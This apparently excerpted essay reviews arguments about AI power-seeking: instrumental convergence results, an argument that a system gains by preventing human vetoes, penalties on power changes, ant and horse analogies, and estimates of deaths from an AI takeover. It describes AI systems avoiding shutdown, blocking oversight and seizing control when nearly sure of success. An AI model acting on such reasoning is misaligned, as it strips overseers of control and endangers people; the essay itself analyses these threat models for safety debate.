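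A sophisticated agent would presumably notice that the rooms are all alike and value them equally. We could then infer little about its behavior from the number of states, and the fact that shutdown is a single state would no longer make the agent likely to avoid it. Defenders could reply that the outside world contains many more differences that a goal could depend on than a room full of sheep does. That is plausible, but it assumes something about which goals are likely, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption.

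Thorstad's last objection is that shuffled goals may be irrelevant to the agent in question. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person was lucky not to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more shuffled versions that favour crime, without making the person any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, we can infer what an AI will probably do from counting goals only if its training could easily have produced the other goals. In the small case, three-quarters of the orders favour staying on, but that fraction is a probability only because every order in the example is equally likely.

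### What if the goals really were random?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. Gallow asks what a superintelligence called Sia would probably do if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires.

Gallow first separates what would be useful to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. If the superintelligence Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology first would just delay the milk. Some people reply that seeking power would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about Sia's desires. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental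 Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

Gallow then proves that in any one-off choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With three or more actions, Sia leans slightly towards those that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three actions, the most predictable has a 38% chance of being best and the least predictable 29%. Over a series of choices, Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires unchanged and towards actions that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, and concludes that these results give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

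The small case shows how this can be consistent with the theorem. Suppose that staying on sends the agent to A, B or C at random. The agent then compares the reward of Off with the average of the other three. If Off is worth 3, the others average about 2.3 and shutdown is better. If Off is worth 2, they average about 2.7 and staying on is better. Across all 24 orders, staying on is better half the time, as Gallow's result predicts. That share rises to three-quarters only when the agent can choose between A, B and C after staying on, and Gallow agrees that random desires favour this kind of choice.

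For the same reason, we can't learn much about resources from one-off choices. Money and computing power are useful because an agent can spend them later, which it can't do if it makes only one choice.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, generalizes this point. In the paper, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more. It is virtually certain to choose that position if it widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or energy might. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, assuming that a surviving agent can imitate the effects of its own death by doing nothing.

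Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict in every such case what random agents will tend to do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 25%, with the other nine equally likely to make up the rest. An agent that would be happy with anything but one outcome is certain to be satisfied in the first position and has about a 92% chance in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has an 11% chance in the first position and a 25% chance in the second. Which position offers more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes would satisfy the agent.

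This problem largely disappears when absolute power is available, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can choose the one it likes best. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for systems with a good chance of getting such power than for systems with many strong rivals, for which seeking power is risky. But the argument was supposed to explain how a system would come to threaten everyone, and it works best for a system that already has nearly enough power to do so.

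Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept anyone's choice of toppings, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as people presumably wouldn't if a system wanted their farmland. Tarsney doesn't give a formal account of when this happens, leaving it to later work.

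### An argument without a distribution of goals

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid counting goals. If people can cancel a system's goal, the system can expect to achieve less of it than if they couldn't, so reducing the chance of a veto is useful to the system, other things being equal. This is true whether the goal involves paperclips or sand grains, so the argument doesn't require estimating how likely either goal is.

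Clark's conclusion holds only if the system maximises expected success and its goal does not itself depend on the welfare of the people who hold the veto. The system must also treat its goal as settled, meaning that it never sees a human veto as evidence that the goal is wrong or that it is pursuing the goal badly. A system that is unsure of its goal may prefer to keep human oversight, because people could correct its mistakes.

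According to Clark, even a system that cares about human welfare might still make sure that people never use their veto. Killing people would defeat its goal, but preventing a veto might not harm anyone. People would then lose control without anyone dying, which is a different danger from the one in the anthill comparison.

This reply deals with Gallow's random desires and with Thorstad's objection to shuffling, but it doesn't establish Thorstad's third claim. Clark concedes that it shows the direction of an incentive but not its size. Suppose a system that accepts human oversight has a 98% chance of success and a 2% chance that people will cancel its goal, which would mean total failure. If a failed attempt to disempower people would also mean total failure, the attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 98% chance of working. An easier option might be to behave so well that nobody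 wants to cancel the goal. Seizing control becomes attractive when the system is nearly certain to win, or when control would also bring it large gains of other kinds, such as the resources of a planet.

Clark also cites a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar that answers part of Thorstad's complaint about shuffling. They considered only goals that fit what a system did in training, and argued that a system with such a goal would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. The result is mathematical and assumes that training produces a goal of this kind.

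### Would modest, impatient or mixed goals be safer?

Even a goal that a system can finish could lead it to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again in case it had made a mistake, and then build better instruments to check the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but an AI with no other goal would keep checking and would keep acquiring the resources to do so.

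This works only if the agent loses nothing it cares about by checking. Suppose it starts with a 1% doubt, each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, and the agent considers each check as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of failure. It stops after four checks, because a fifth would reduce the doubt by slightly less than one in a million. A modest goal with even a tiny penalty for effort could therefore be much safer than a modest goal alone, provided the penalty covers everything the agent might use.

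Impatience can also weaken the incentive. In the small case, suppose that staying on leads first to a corridor with its own reward, and only then to A, B or C. An agent that cares only about its next reward just compares Off with the corridor. If every order of rewards is equally likely, it prefers shutdown half the time instead of a quarter. But Bostrom notes that an agent that discounts future gains also discounts future losses, so it might still plan to send out probes in 100 million years. Impatience discourages power-seeking most when the agent has to give something up now and benefits much later. It would also make a system worse at long projects, which are among the main reasons to build one.

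Thorstad's several goals keep him from robbing banks because some of them concern other people. A system that wanted paperclips, sand counts and digits of pi would have three reasons to take farmland and none to leave it alone, much like the robot with an incomplete proxy goal. An aversion to seeking power would help more directly, but developers would have to build it in. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about a system's preferences, we have no more reason to expect such an aversion than an attraction to power.

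### Penalising changes in power

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner developed with colleagues, is an attempt to do this. It gives an agent its main task and also a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The agent never has to achieve the auxiliary goals. It loses reward whenever an action changes how well it *could* achieve them, compared with doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

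adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing. R is the reward for the main task, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be.

Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and pushing a crate into a corner lowers one of them to 4. The penalty of 6 is divided by a scale of 20 and multiplied by λ, which was 0.67 in Turner's tests, so the agent loses about 0.2 of reward. If it seized resources that raised both values to 20, it would lose 0.67. The formula penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes *more* able to achieve other goals, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from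 avoiding shutdown.

Turner tested the method in five small grid worlds. The basic version compared the effects of a single action with those of doing nothing, while the planning version simulated several steps ahead.

| What the agent should not do | Ordinary learner | Basic version | Planning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bump into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
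| Disable its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescue a vase, then put it back to be smashed | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stop a pallet that is on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The agents used 30 random auxiliary goals, though five were enough, and none of these goals referred to crates or people. But when λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task.

The basic version failed the off-switch test because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then disabling it. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, those choices are worth 250 and 249 at the discount rate in the tests. The penalty was therefore only 1, although the difference between disabling the switch and accepting shutdown was 250. The planning version avoided this mistake by looking nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A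 superintelligence might gain power over months, in a world that nobody can model perfectly, so a similar penalty could miss most of that gain.

The method does work in more complicated environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a set of tasks in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With just one random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. But Turner acknowledges in his 2022 thesis, which collects this work, that it offers no method that reliably prevents power-seeking.

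In August 2026, Clark described a different idea as the leading proposal for keeping AI systems open to correction. The proposal, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is to design agents with incomplete preferences, so that they don't prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one. Clark's argument doesn't apply to such agents, because it assumes that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes.

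## Does the comparison with ants hold?

Most people meet this debate through the anthill comparison, and many take it as evidence as well as illustration. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, used it to answer the magazine publisher Michael Shermer, who had argued that fears of evil machines project human emotions onto computers. Torres replied that a machine can cause harm without hatred, just as a heat-seeking missile can hit its target without feelings.

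The comparison works for showing that killing doesn't require malice, because a single anthill destroyed without malice is enough to prove it.

Torres goes further, and writes that a superintelligence with slightly different goals could cause human extinction "for the very same reason" that construction workers kill ants. But construction workers destroy colonies without wiping out the species. Whether the stronger party causes extinction depends on how much of the Earth it uses, which we can't learn from the comparison. We also can't learn from it how likely a superintelligence is to behave like a builder, since people picked builders for the example because builders kill ants. They could have picked beekeepers, who are also much cleverer than insects but look after them.

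### Why are there still so many ants?

Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022) that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive, or 2.5 million for every person. They gathered 489 studies in which ecologists had counted ants, including leaf-litter samples that covered more than 26,800 square metres in total. They scaled up the densities separately for each biome, a broad type of habitat such as savannah or tropical forest. They then corrected for workers inside nests and ants in the treetops, which litter samples miss.

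*Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) argues that the total is probably too low. Ecologists count treetop ants by filling the trees with insecticide fog and collecting what falls. At one site in Borneo, fogging every layer of the canopy brought down 806 ants per square metre, while fogging from the ground brought down 40. Another error could inflate the total, because ecologists probably sample wild places more often than damaged ones, and plantations generally have fewer ants than forests. Nobody has a good earlier count, so we can't tell whether ants have declined. The estimate shows that ants can live alongside a far more intelligent species, but it doesn't show that they have come to no harm.

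People who defend the comparison reply that ants survive because human technology is limited, which is partly true. In 1957 the US government set out to eradicate the red imported fire ant from the southern states. It treated millions of acres with poison over the next two decades, but the ants kept spreading. Most other ants survive because nobody wants their patch of soil, but a system that covered the planet with machinery would use every patch. This reply assumes industry on that scale, so anyone who uses it needs separate evidence that a superintelligence would build so much.

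Ants also need very little room. A colony can live under a paving stone, while feeding one person today takes a world average of roughly 6,000 square metres of farmland and pasture. If a stronger species took most of the land, the remainder might still support plenty of ants but very few people.

### Species that people have wiped out

Larger animals are a better guide to what might happen to people. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) counted 102 genera (groups of closely related species) that have died out in the last 500 years, most of them mammals or birds. In a study of individual species, described in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025), they found 912 extinctions in data on almost 2 million species, or about one in 2,200. The true share must be higher,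 because many species have probably disappeared without anyone noticing.

People wanted very few of these species gone. There are exceptions, such as the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator that Tasmania's government paid hunters to kill. But malice doesn't appear among the main causes of damage to nature in the 2019 global assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity. It ranked five causes, starting with the largest:

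1. changes in how people use land and sea
2. direct exploitation, such as hunting, fishing and logging
3. climate change
4. pollution
5. invasive species

The second involves killing on purpose, usually for food or materials, while the other four harm wildlife mainly as a side effect. Land use looks likely to remain the largest single threat for at least the next few decades, according to *LIFE*, a paper on mapping extinction risk.

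The Xerces Blue butterfly is a case of the first cause. It lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco, where its caterpillars ate deerweed, and the city grew over the dunes. An entomologist reportedly collected the last specimens in March 1941. *Whole genomes from the extinct Xerces Blue butterfly* notes that it is thought to be the first butterfly that people drove to global extinction. *Museum genomics reveals the Xerces blue butterfly* reports a suggestion that newly introduced Argentine ants also contributed by displacing the native ants that protected the caterpillars. The evidence is mixed, because elsewhere Argentine ants look after related caterpillars themselves.

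Most of the 912 extinctions happened on islands, often because people had brought rats, pigs or goats. CREAF (2026), an ecological research centre near Barcelona, reports that Hawaii has lost 70% of its land birds and that Rodrigues, in the Indian Ocean, has lost all its native reptiles. People with much the same motives therefore caused losses ranging from one in 2,200 worldwide to every native reptile on Rodrigues. Much of the difference came from whether the animals also lived elsewhere. Living on every continent would protect people from local damage, but not from a system that changed the whole planet, because people live nowhere else.

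Strict indifference might do more harm than humans have done to other species. Saban and Wiens found that extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have declined since. Wiens partly credits the many people who work to save species, which a strictly indifferent system would not do.

### Could people trade their way to safety?

The researcher Katja Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, objects to a different part of the comparison, the assumption that ants have nothing to offer. People often make this assumption when they reply "we don't trade with ants" to the suggestion that a powerful AI might trade with people instead of killing them. Grace thinks ants have plenty to offer, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects off crops and checking walls for rot.

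Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, so $5 might be enough to get them to clean instead of forage. They could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass, which Grace estimates at about 70 grams of meat a day, and the floor might collect 50 grams of crumbs. Light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour.

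On this view, the deal never happens because people can't explain the job to ants or promise to pay them. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't exist. Even someone with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which would spare the system the effort of killing them. That offer is much less useful if the system's goals require all the land, because people would have nowhere to move.

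Species of unequal power sometimes reach an arrangement without language. People could kill far more bees than they do, but they keep them for honey and pollination. Geladas, monkeys that live in the Ethiopian highlands, let wolves hunt rodents among them, and the wolves mostly leave the geladas' young alone. Swimmers avoid jellyfish rather than trying to exterminate them. Greater power makes it easier both to avoid a nuisance and to destroy it, so we can't tell from power alone which the stronger side will choose. But these examples are a biased sample, because they leave out species that their neighbours wiped out.

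Colonial history is a harder test of Grace's argument, since the two sides could talk. In 1835 the settler John Batman made a treaty with Aboriginal elders for land around what is now Melbourne, offering blankets, knives, flour and other goods. The governor of New South Wales declared the treaty void, saying the land belonged to the British Crown, and settlers took it anyway. Talking can also help the stronger side. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred Spaniards and defeated the Aztec Empire by negotiating with its local enemies, thousands of whom joined him.

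These cases show that being able to bargain isn't enough if nobody will enforce the bargain. They are weaker evidence about indifference, because colonists wanted land, gold, labour and converts, and often had strong feelings about the people they met. Many of the deaths were a side effect, however, because the colonists carried diseases they didn't understand.

### What happened to horses

Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually, though not necessarily as soon as they become powerful. Machines have already replaced horses in a similar way. People communicated with horses well enough to work with them for thousands of years, and both benefited, until machines could do the work for less.

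Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* attributes the fall to tractors as well as cars. Numbers held up at first, and dropped once farmers had both. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, put the number of horses and mules at almost 26 million in 1920 and less than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of about 87%. A 1943 study in the South found that using a tractor instead of mules cut operating costs by up to half for some jobs. Farmers sent many of the unwanted animals to slaughter. In 1956, about 49% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms became animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

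Grace's ants would be worth hiring because a day of their cleaning is worth more than the sugar they eat in a day. Horses stopped meeting that condition when tractors lowered the value of their work below the cost of feeding them. As economists often point out, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but the weaker party's share of the gain might not be enough to live on.

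The United States still has 6.65 million horses, according to the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study*, and most of them aren't used to pull loads. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) finds that people now keep horses mainly for sport, recreation and therapy, partly because horses "tug at the human heart". In Maryland, owners who belonged to a horse association spent about $19,000 on each recreational horse in 2022. Some breeds became more common than ever. Thoroughbred breeders registered about 2,000 foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, because people enjoy racing.

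Horses survived after machines replaced them at work because some people like them. A strictly indifferent system wouldn't care about anyone, but one with even slight concern for people might leave them alone if it had to give up very little to do so.

People have a large advantage over horses because they can own property. A horse lived on what its work was worth, but a person can also live on rent or savings. If AI systems respected property, people could support themselves even after their work stopped being useful. But property depends on whoever has the power to enforce it, as Batman's treaty illustrates. The comparison with horses is therefore most worrying if people lose control as well as their jobs.

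### What if ants had designed us?

Ants had no say in how human minds developed, whereas people choose the data and rewards that shape an AI system. If ants had been able to make people feel pain whenever they stepped on one, builders would probably route roads around anthills. This difference matters more than the others because the whole argument depends on the AI's goals, which the anthill comparison assumes. It doesn't settle the question, since training can produce a goal that only approximates the intended one, but it makes people's indifference to ants poor evidence that an AI would be indifferent to people.

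In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants succeeded in aligning humans with themselves. The chapter is mostly imaginary memoirs by humans who faithfully do what ants want, as ants understand it. The humans follow a different rule in each memoir.

| What the humans do | What happens to the ants |
|---|---|
| Only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies, and the humans carry on with their jobs |
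| Whatever brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | The humans farm anteaters and release them beside colonies |
| Study the world, but help only in the old ways | The humans identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
| Give information but never act | The ants learn where food is, but can't grasp what an infection is |
| Act on their own theories, using only actions that ants would recognise | The humans lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
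| Anything that leaves the anthill and its surroundings unchanged | The humans defend the ants from other planets, and the ants can never leave Earth |
| What they think ants would want if they understood everything | A council argues about it, then sends some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light |

A simple creature's instructions use its own concepts, and the most useful things a powerful helper could do may not fit any of them. Ants, for example, can't ask for an antifungal. Humans who keep to what ants understand can't help them much, but if they go beyond it, they have to decide for themselves what is good for ants, which is no longer what people usually mean by aligning AI.

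In most of these stories, humans fail to help the ants. The disease would have struck anyway, and only the anteater farms clearly leave the ants worse off than they would have been without humans. The ants in the sixth memoir are very safe, and Conitzer allows that some readers might settle for an outcome like that. The chapter therefore gives more reason to doubt that a superintelligence would give people everything they could want than to expect that it would kill them.

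Whether the comparison holds also depends on how large the gap is. Nobody can explain infection to an ant, but a doctor can explain it to a child, and an AI might be able to explain a great deal to an adult. Conitzer considers whether people could follow a superintelligence's reasoning with enough time and help, but sees no reason to be confident that they could. A century after physicists developed quantum theory, they still have little intuitive grasp of it, but they can check its predictions and use it to build things, which is far more than an ant could do with the idea of a fungus. People might likewise be able to judge a superintelligence's plan by its results without understanding every step, as long as the results arrived while the plan could still be stopped.

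The record of extinctions deserves more weight than the other comparisons. It shows that a capable species can destroy others on a large scale while pursuing unrelated goals, and that it does the most damage where its victims have nowhere else to go. The example of horses is a reason not to rely on being useful for protection. The ant comparison shows little more than that killing doesn't require hatred. We can't infer from any of these cases how likely a superintelligence is to be indifferent, because the animals never had a chance to train the people who harmed them.

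## Would a slight concern for people be enough to spare them?

A powerful AI might keep people alive out of fondness, much as people keep horses they no longer need. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, even when they agree that an AI takeover is possible, meaning that misaligned AI systems could gain effectively all power against people's will. Both sides accept one part of the anthill argument, since they think that a system with that much power and no reason to preserve people would kill everyone.

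They disagree about whether the system would have such a reason. In the comments on his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, which argued from the energy in the biosphere, Soares said he had meant only to explain why an utterly indifferent AI would kill people. He acknowledged that the case for expecting everyone to die also depends on AI being unlikely to care about people at all. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a tiny amount of care could be enough for an AI to spare people. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, not 99%.

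### What it would cost to leave people alive

Suppose a system encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere but leaves a hole so that light still reaches the Earth. The Earth's radius, R, is about 6.4 million metres, and its distance from the Sun, d, is about 150 billion metres. Sunlight that has travelled that far has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², and the Earth catches the part that falls on a disc with an area of πR². Its share is therefore

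πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), used this figure against enthusiasts for rapid AI progress who say that a superintelligence will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault would hardly miss that money, but that doesn't mean he would give it away.

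Readers objected that Arnault gives millions to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. One added that people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have, a more sympathetic request than asking for a gift. Yudkowsky intended a narrower comparison. Arnault could spend $77 on anything, but the size of his fortune gives him no reason to want any particular thing. Even if he spent it at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more possible purchases than that. The essay therefore refutes the argument that a superintelligence would spare people just because it had so much, but leaves open whether it would care about them.

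If a superintelligence did care about people, it would need very little energy to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth (before counting the losses in growing food).

Let c be what a system would lose by sparing people, as a share of everything it could otherwise achieve, and let w be the value it puts on their survival, measured on the same scale. If it has no other reason to spare or kill them, it spares them when w is greater than c. For a strictly indifferent system w is zero, so it won't spare people if that would lose it anything, however little. A large universe doesn't change this, but it can make c so small that a system with very slight concern would spare them.

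Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion of its resources by killing people. He thought most of what it would lose by sparing them would come from delay. Building industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI down by about a month. He thought that if AI advanced as fast as MIRI expects, the delay would be more like hours or days, so the AI would give up even less by sparing people.

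A month's delay matters only because distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year, so a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range. A system that goes on to use other stars would lose far less by leaving a hole in the Dyson sphere afterwards, because the Sun is only one of at least 100 billion stars in our galaxy.

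Soares had also argued that an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival. Christiano thought this was a real danger from a weak AI but a negligible one from a very powerful AI, which could make itself almost perfectly safe from people using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant pointed out that such an AI could assign several AI guards to every person, and that the guards would use little energy compared with the person's body.

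Because sparing people would take so few resources, Christiano concluded that an AI's preferences about people matter more than what it would gain by killing them. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival could decide the outcome. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on things they care about only a little, such as respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano expects training to give AIs messy preferences too, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI gives human survival exactly zero weight. This is a good argument against near-certainty that an AI would be wholly indifferent, but a weaker reason to expect concern, because its main example of a mind with many small preferences is the human one.

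### An estimate that half of people would die

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated the death toll of an AI takeover in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If misaligned AI systems take over, Greenblatt expects about half of the people now alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. The first figure is an average over possible outcomes, so it doesn't mean that a death toll of half is especially likely.

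The notes give three reasons why people might die:

- Killing large numbers of them could help an AI take over or stay in power, and failed attempts could also kill many.
- Industrial expansion could destroy what they live on.
- An AI could want to kill them, or to do something equivalent, such as rewiring their minds without consent.

Greenblatt gives most attention to industrial expansion. Keeping people alive would probably delay it by less than a month and very likely by less than a year, which would cost well under a billionth of the resources AI systems could eventually reach. The estimate then takes four steps:

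1. There is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive.
2. There is about a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is enough.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would probably overcome the obstacles. Allowing for this lowers the 20% to about 15%.
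4. Some AI systems might not want rapid expansion, which improves people's chances a little more.

The result is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The table adds the other two causes.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Total deaths, including extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people on average |
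| A wish to kill people | 4% | An 8% chance that many die |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion hasn't already killed everyone | About 25% of people on average |

The middle column comes to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt thinks about 35% of people would die on average, which adds another quarter or so and brings the total to about half.

These figures are judgments, and Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. The result is also very sensitive to the estimated 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little. One reader put that chance at 10–15% at most. Using 15% and leaving Greenblatt's other obstacles unchanged raises the chance that the motivation is missing or too weak from about 28% to about 87%, so anyone who rejects the 85% has little reason to accept the conclusion.

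The 85% also includes motives other than concern. An AI might keep people alive because somebody else, such as aliens it expects to meet, would pay it to. Greenblatt also counts acausal trade, a proposed kind of bargain in which parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. A strictly indifferent AI could respond to either incentive. Soares accepted that an AI might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but said this isn't what people have in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave them alone.

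*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a more ordinary incentive. In its model, a misaligned superintelligence decides whether to trade with people or steal from them. If people can flee, stealing everything now would leave less to take later, so a patient system holds back. If people are trapped, it takes some of what they make but not all. They can get it to pay in advance by threatening to produce only enough to live on, but the threat works only as long as they make something the system wants and can't get more easily another way.

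Survival might also be grim. Greenblatt warns that an AI with very little concern for people could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Keeping people in shelters would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and scanning them might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. The estimates count scanning as death only if the person wouldn't accept it on reflection. Someone who thinks a copy on a computer is never the same person would get a higher death toll from the same predictions.

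### Would a takeover kill almost everyone or almost no one?

In a 2026 response to Greenblatt, John-Clark Levin argued that a superintelligence would probably kill either almost everyone or almost no one. Levin gives a 29% chance that people go extinct or survive only in tiny numbers under zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include scenarios without a takeover. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

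Levin's first reason is that people would fight back. If they saw the oceans starting to boil, they would resist desperately, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. An AI that killed billions as a side effect but spared the rest would have to care about people enough not to exterminate them all, but too little to avoid the first few billion deaths. Levin also argues that defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals hold down the death toll of an epidemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses.

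Levin compares an AI takeover to a plane crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. This is because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces forces that kill about half the passengers. Similarly, a takeover would need a very particular mix of abilities and intentions to kill about half of humanity.

The argument about resistance is persuasive if people can still hurt the AI when its factories start to spread. It is less persuasive if the AI already has effectively all power, as Greenblatt assumes, because it would have little to fear from resistance. Disasters can also kill a large share of people without killing everyone. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, although nobody was directing the plague to kill the survivors.

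The 89% also depends on how often a takeover would kill almost no one. Suppose every case in Levin's first two groups is a takeover and no other case is. If about half of people die in the middle group, the average toll is (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%, matching Levin's figure. But if another 10 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost no one, the average would fall to 33 / 47, or about 70%. Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore come from disagreement over whether an AI could take over without killing many people.

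Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would base its decision on how many galaxies it stood to lose. Levin argues that when current models defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. A superintelligence with the same weakness might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so, and the sparing rule would then be a poor guide to its behaviour.

### Caring about people in the wrong way

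Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if an AI cares about people at all, it will care in the wrong way. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book, argues that concern isn't a single quantity that developers can raise or lower. An AI that behaves kindly 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% kind, because its good behaviour could come from motives that lead it to act differently once it has more options. They imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty. It might make people live the same "best" day over and over.

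They also argue that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. Many people want to preserve nature, but given the power, they might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agonising deaths. An AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise want to change them in some ways first. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares made the related argument that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work, and that a very different mind that filled in those details differently would probably end up with something people wouldn't recognise as kindness.

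Even a promising preference can have many meanings. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". It might:

- grant every wish, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction
- keep people apart so that they can't kill each other, while most of them ruin their lives with badly chosen wishes
- satisfy their spite and vengeance as readily as their love
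- hold them to the values of the 2020s for ever
- steer their development towards its own odd tastes
- count nearly all animals as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms
- put everyone's mind on a computer, where the first to master the system becomes a permanent dictator

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these outcomes as illustrations, not predictions. They illustrate well how a slightly caring AI could fail to give people a good life. They are less convincing as reasons to expect extinction, since in most of them people, or at least copies of them, are still alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would probably never reach any of these outcomes, but that depends on their separate claim that training is unlikely to produce even a small preference of this sort.

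A less ambitious kind of concern might also be easier to get right. One reader of Soares's post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, without trying to create new people or improve the existing ones. Leaving people alone requires much less understanding of what is good for them than helping them flourish does. It would still involve difficult choices, because an AI that left people's bodies alone but changed their climate could kill them anyway. But people could tell it that they objected to dangerous heating.

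Some of the disagreement about "doom" comes from people using the word for different outcomes. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a December 2025 survey on a forum for effective altruists, asked readers for the mildest outcome they would call doom. About 80% of the 21 who answered did not count losing control to AI as doom. On a separate question, 12 respondents gave a median estimate of a 15% chance of mass loss of life. These samples are far too small to show what most people in the field think, but they show how two people could expect the same future and give different odds of doom.

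### Does slight concern mean a small share of resources?

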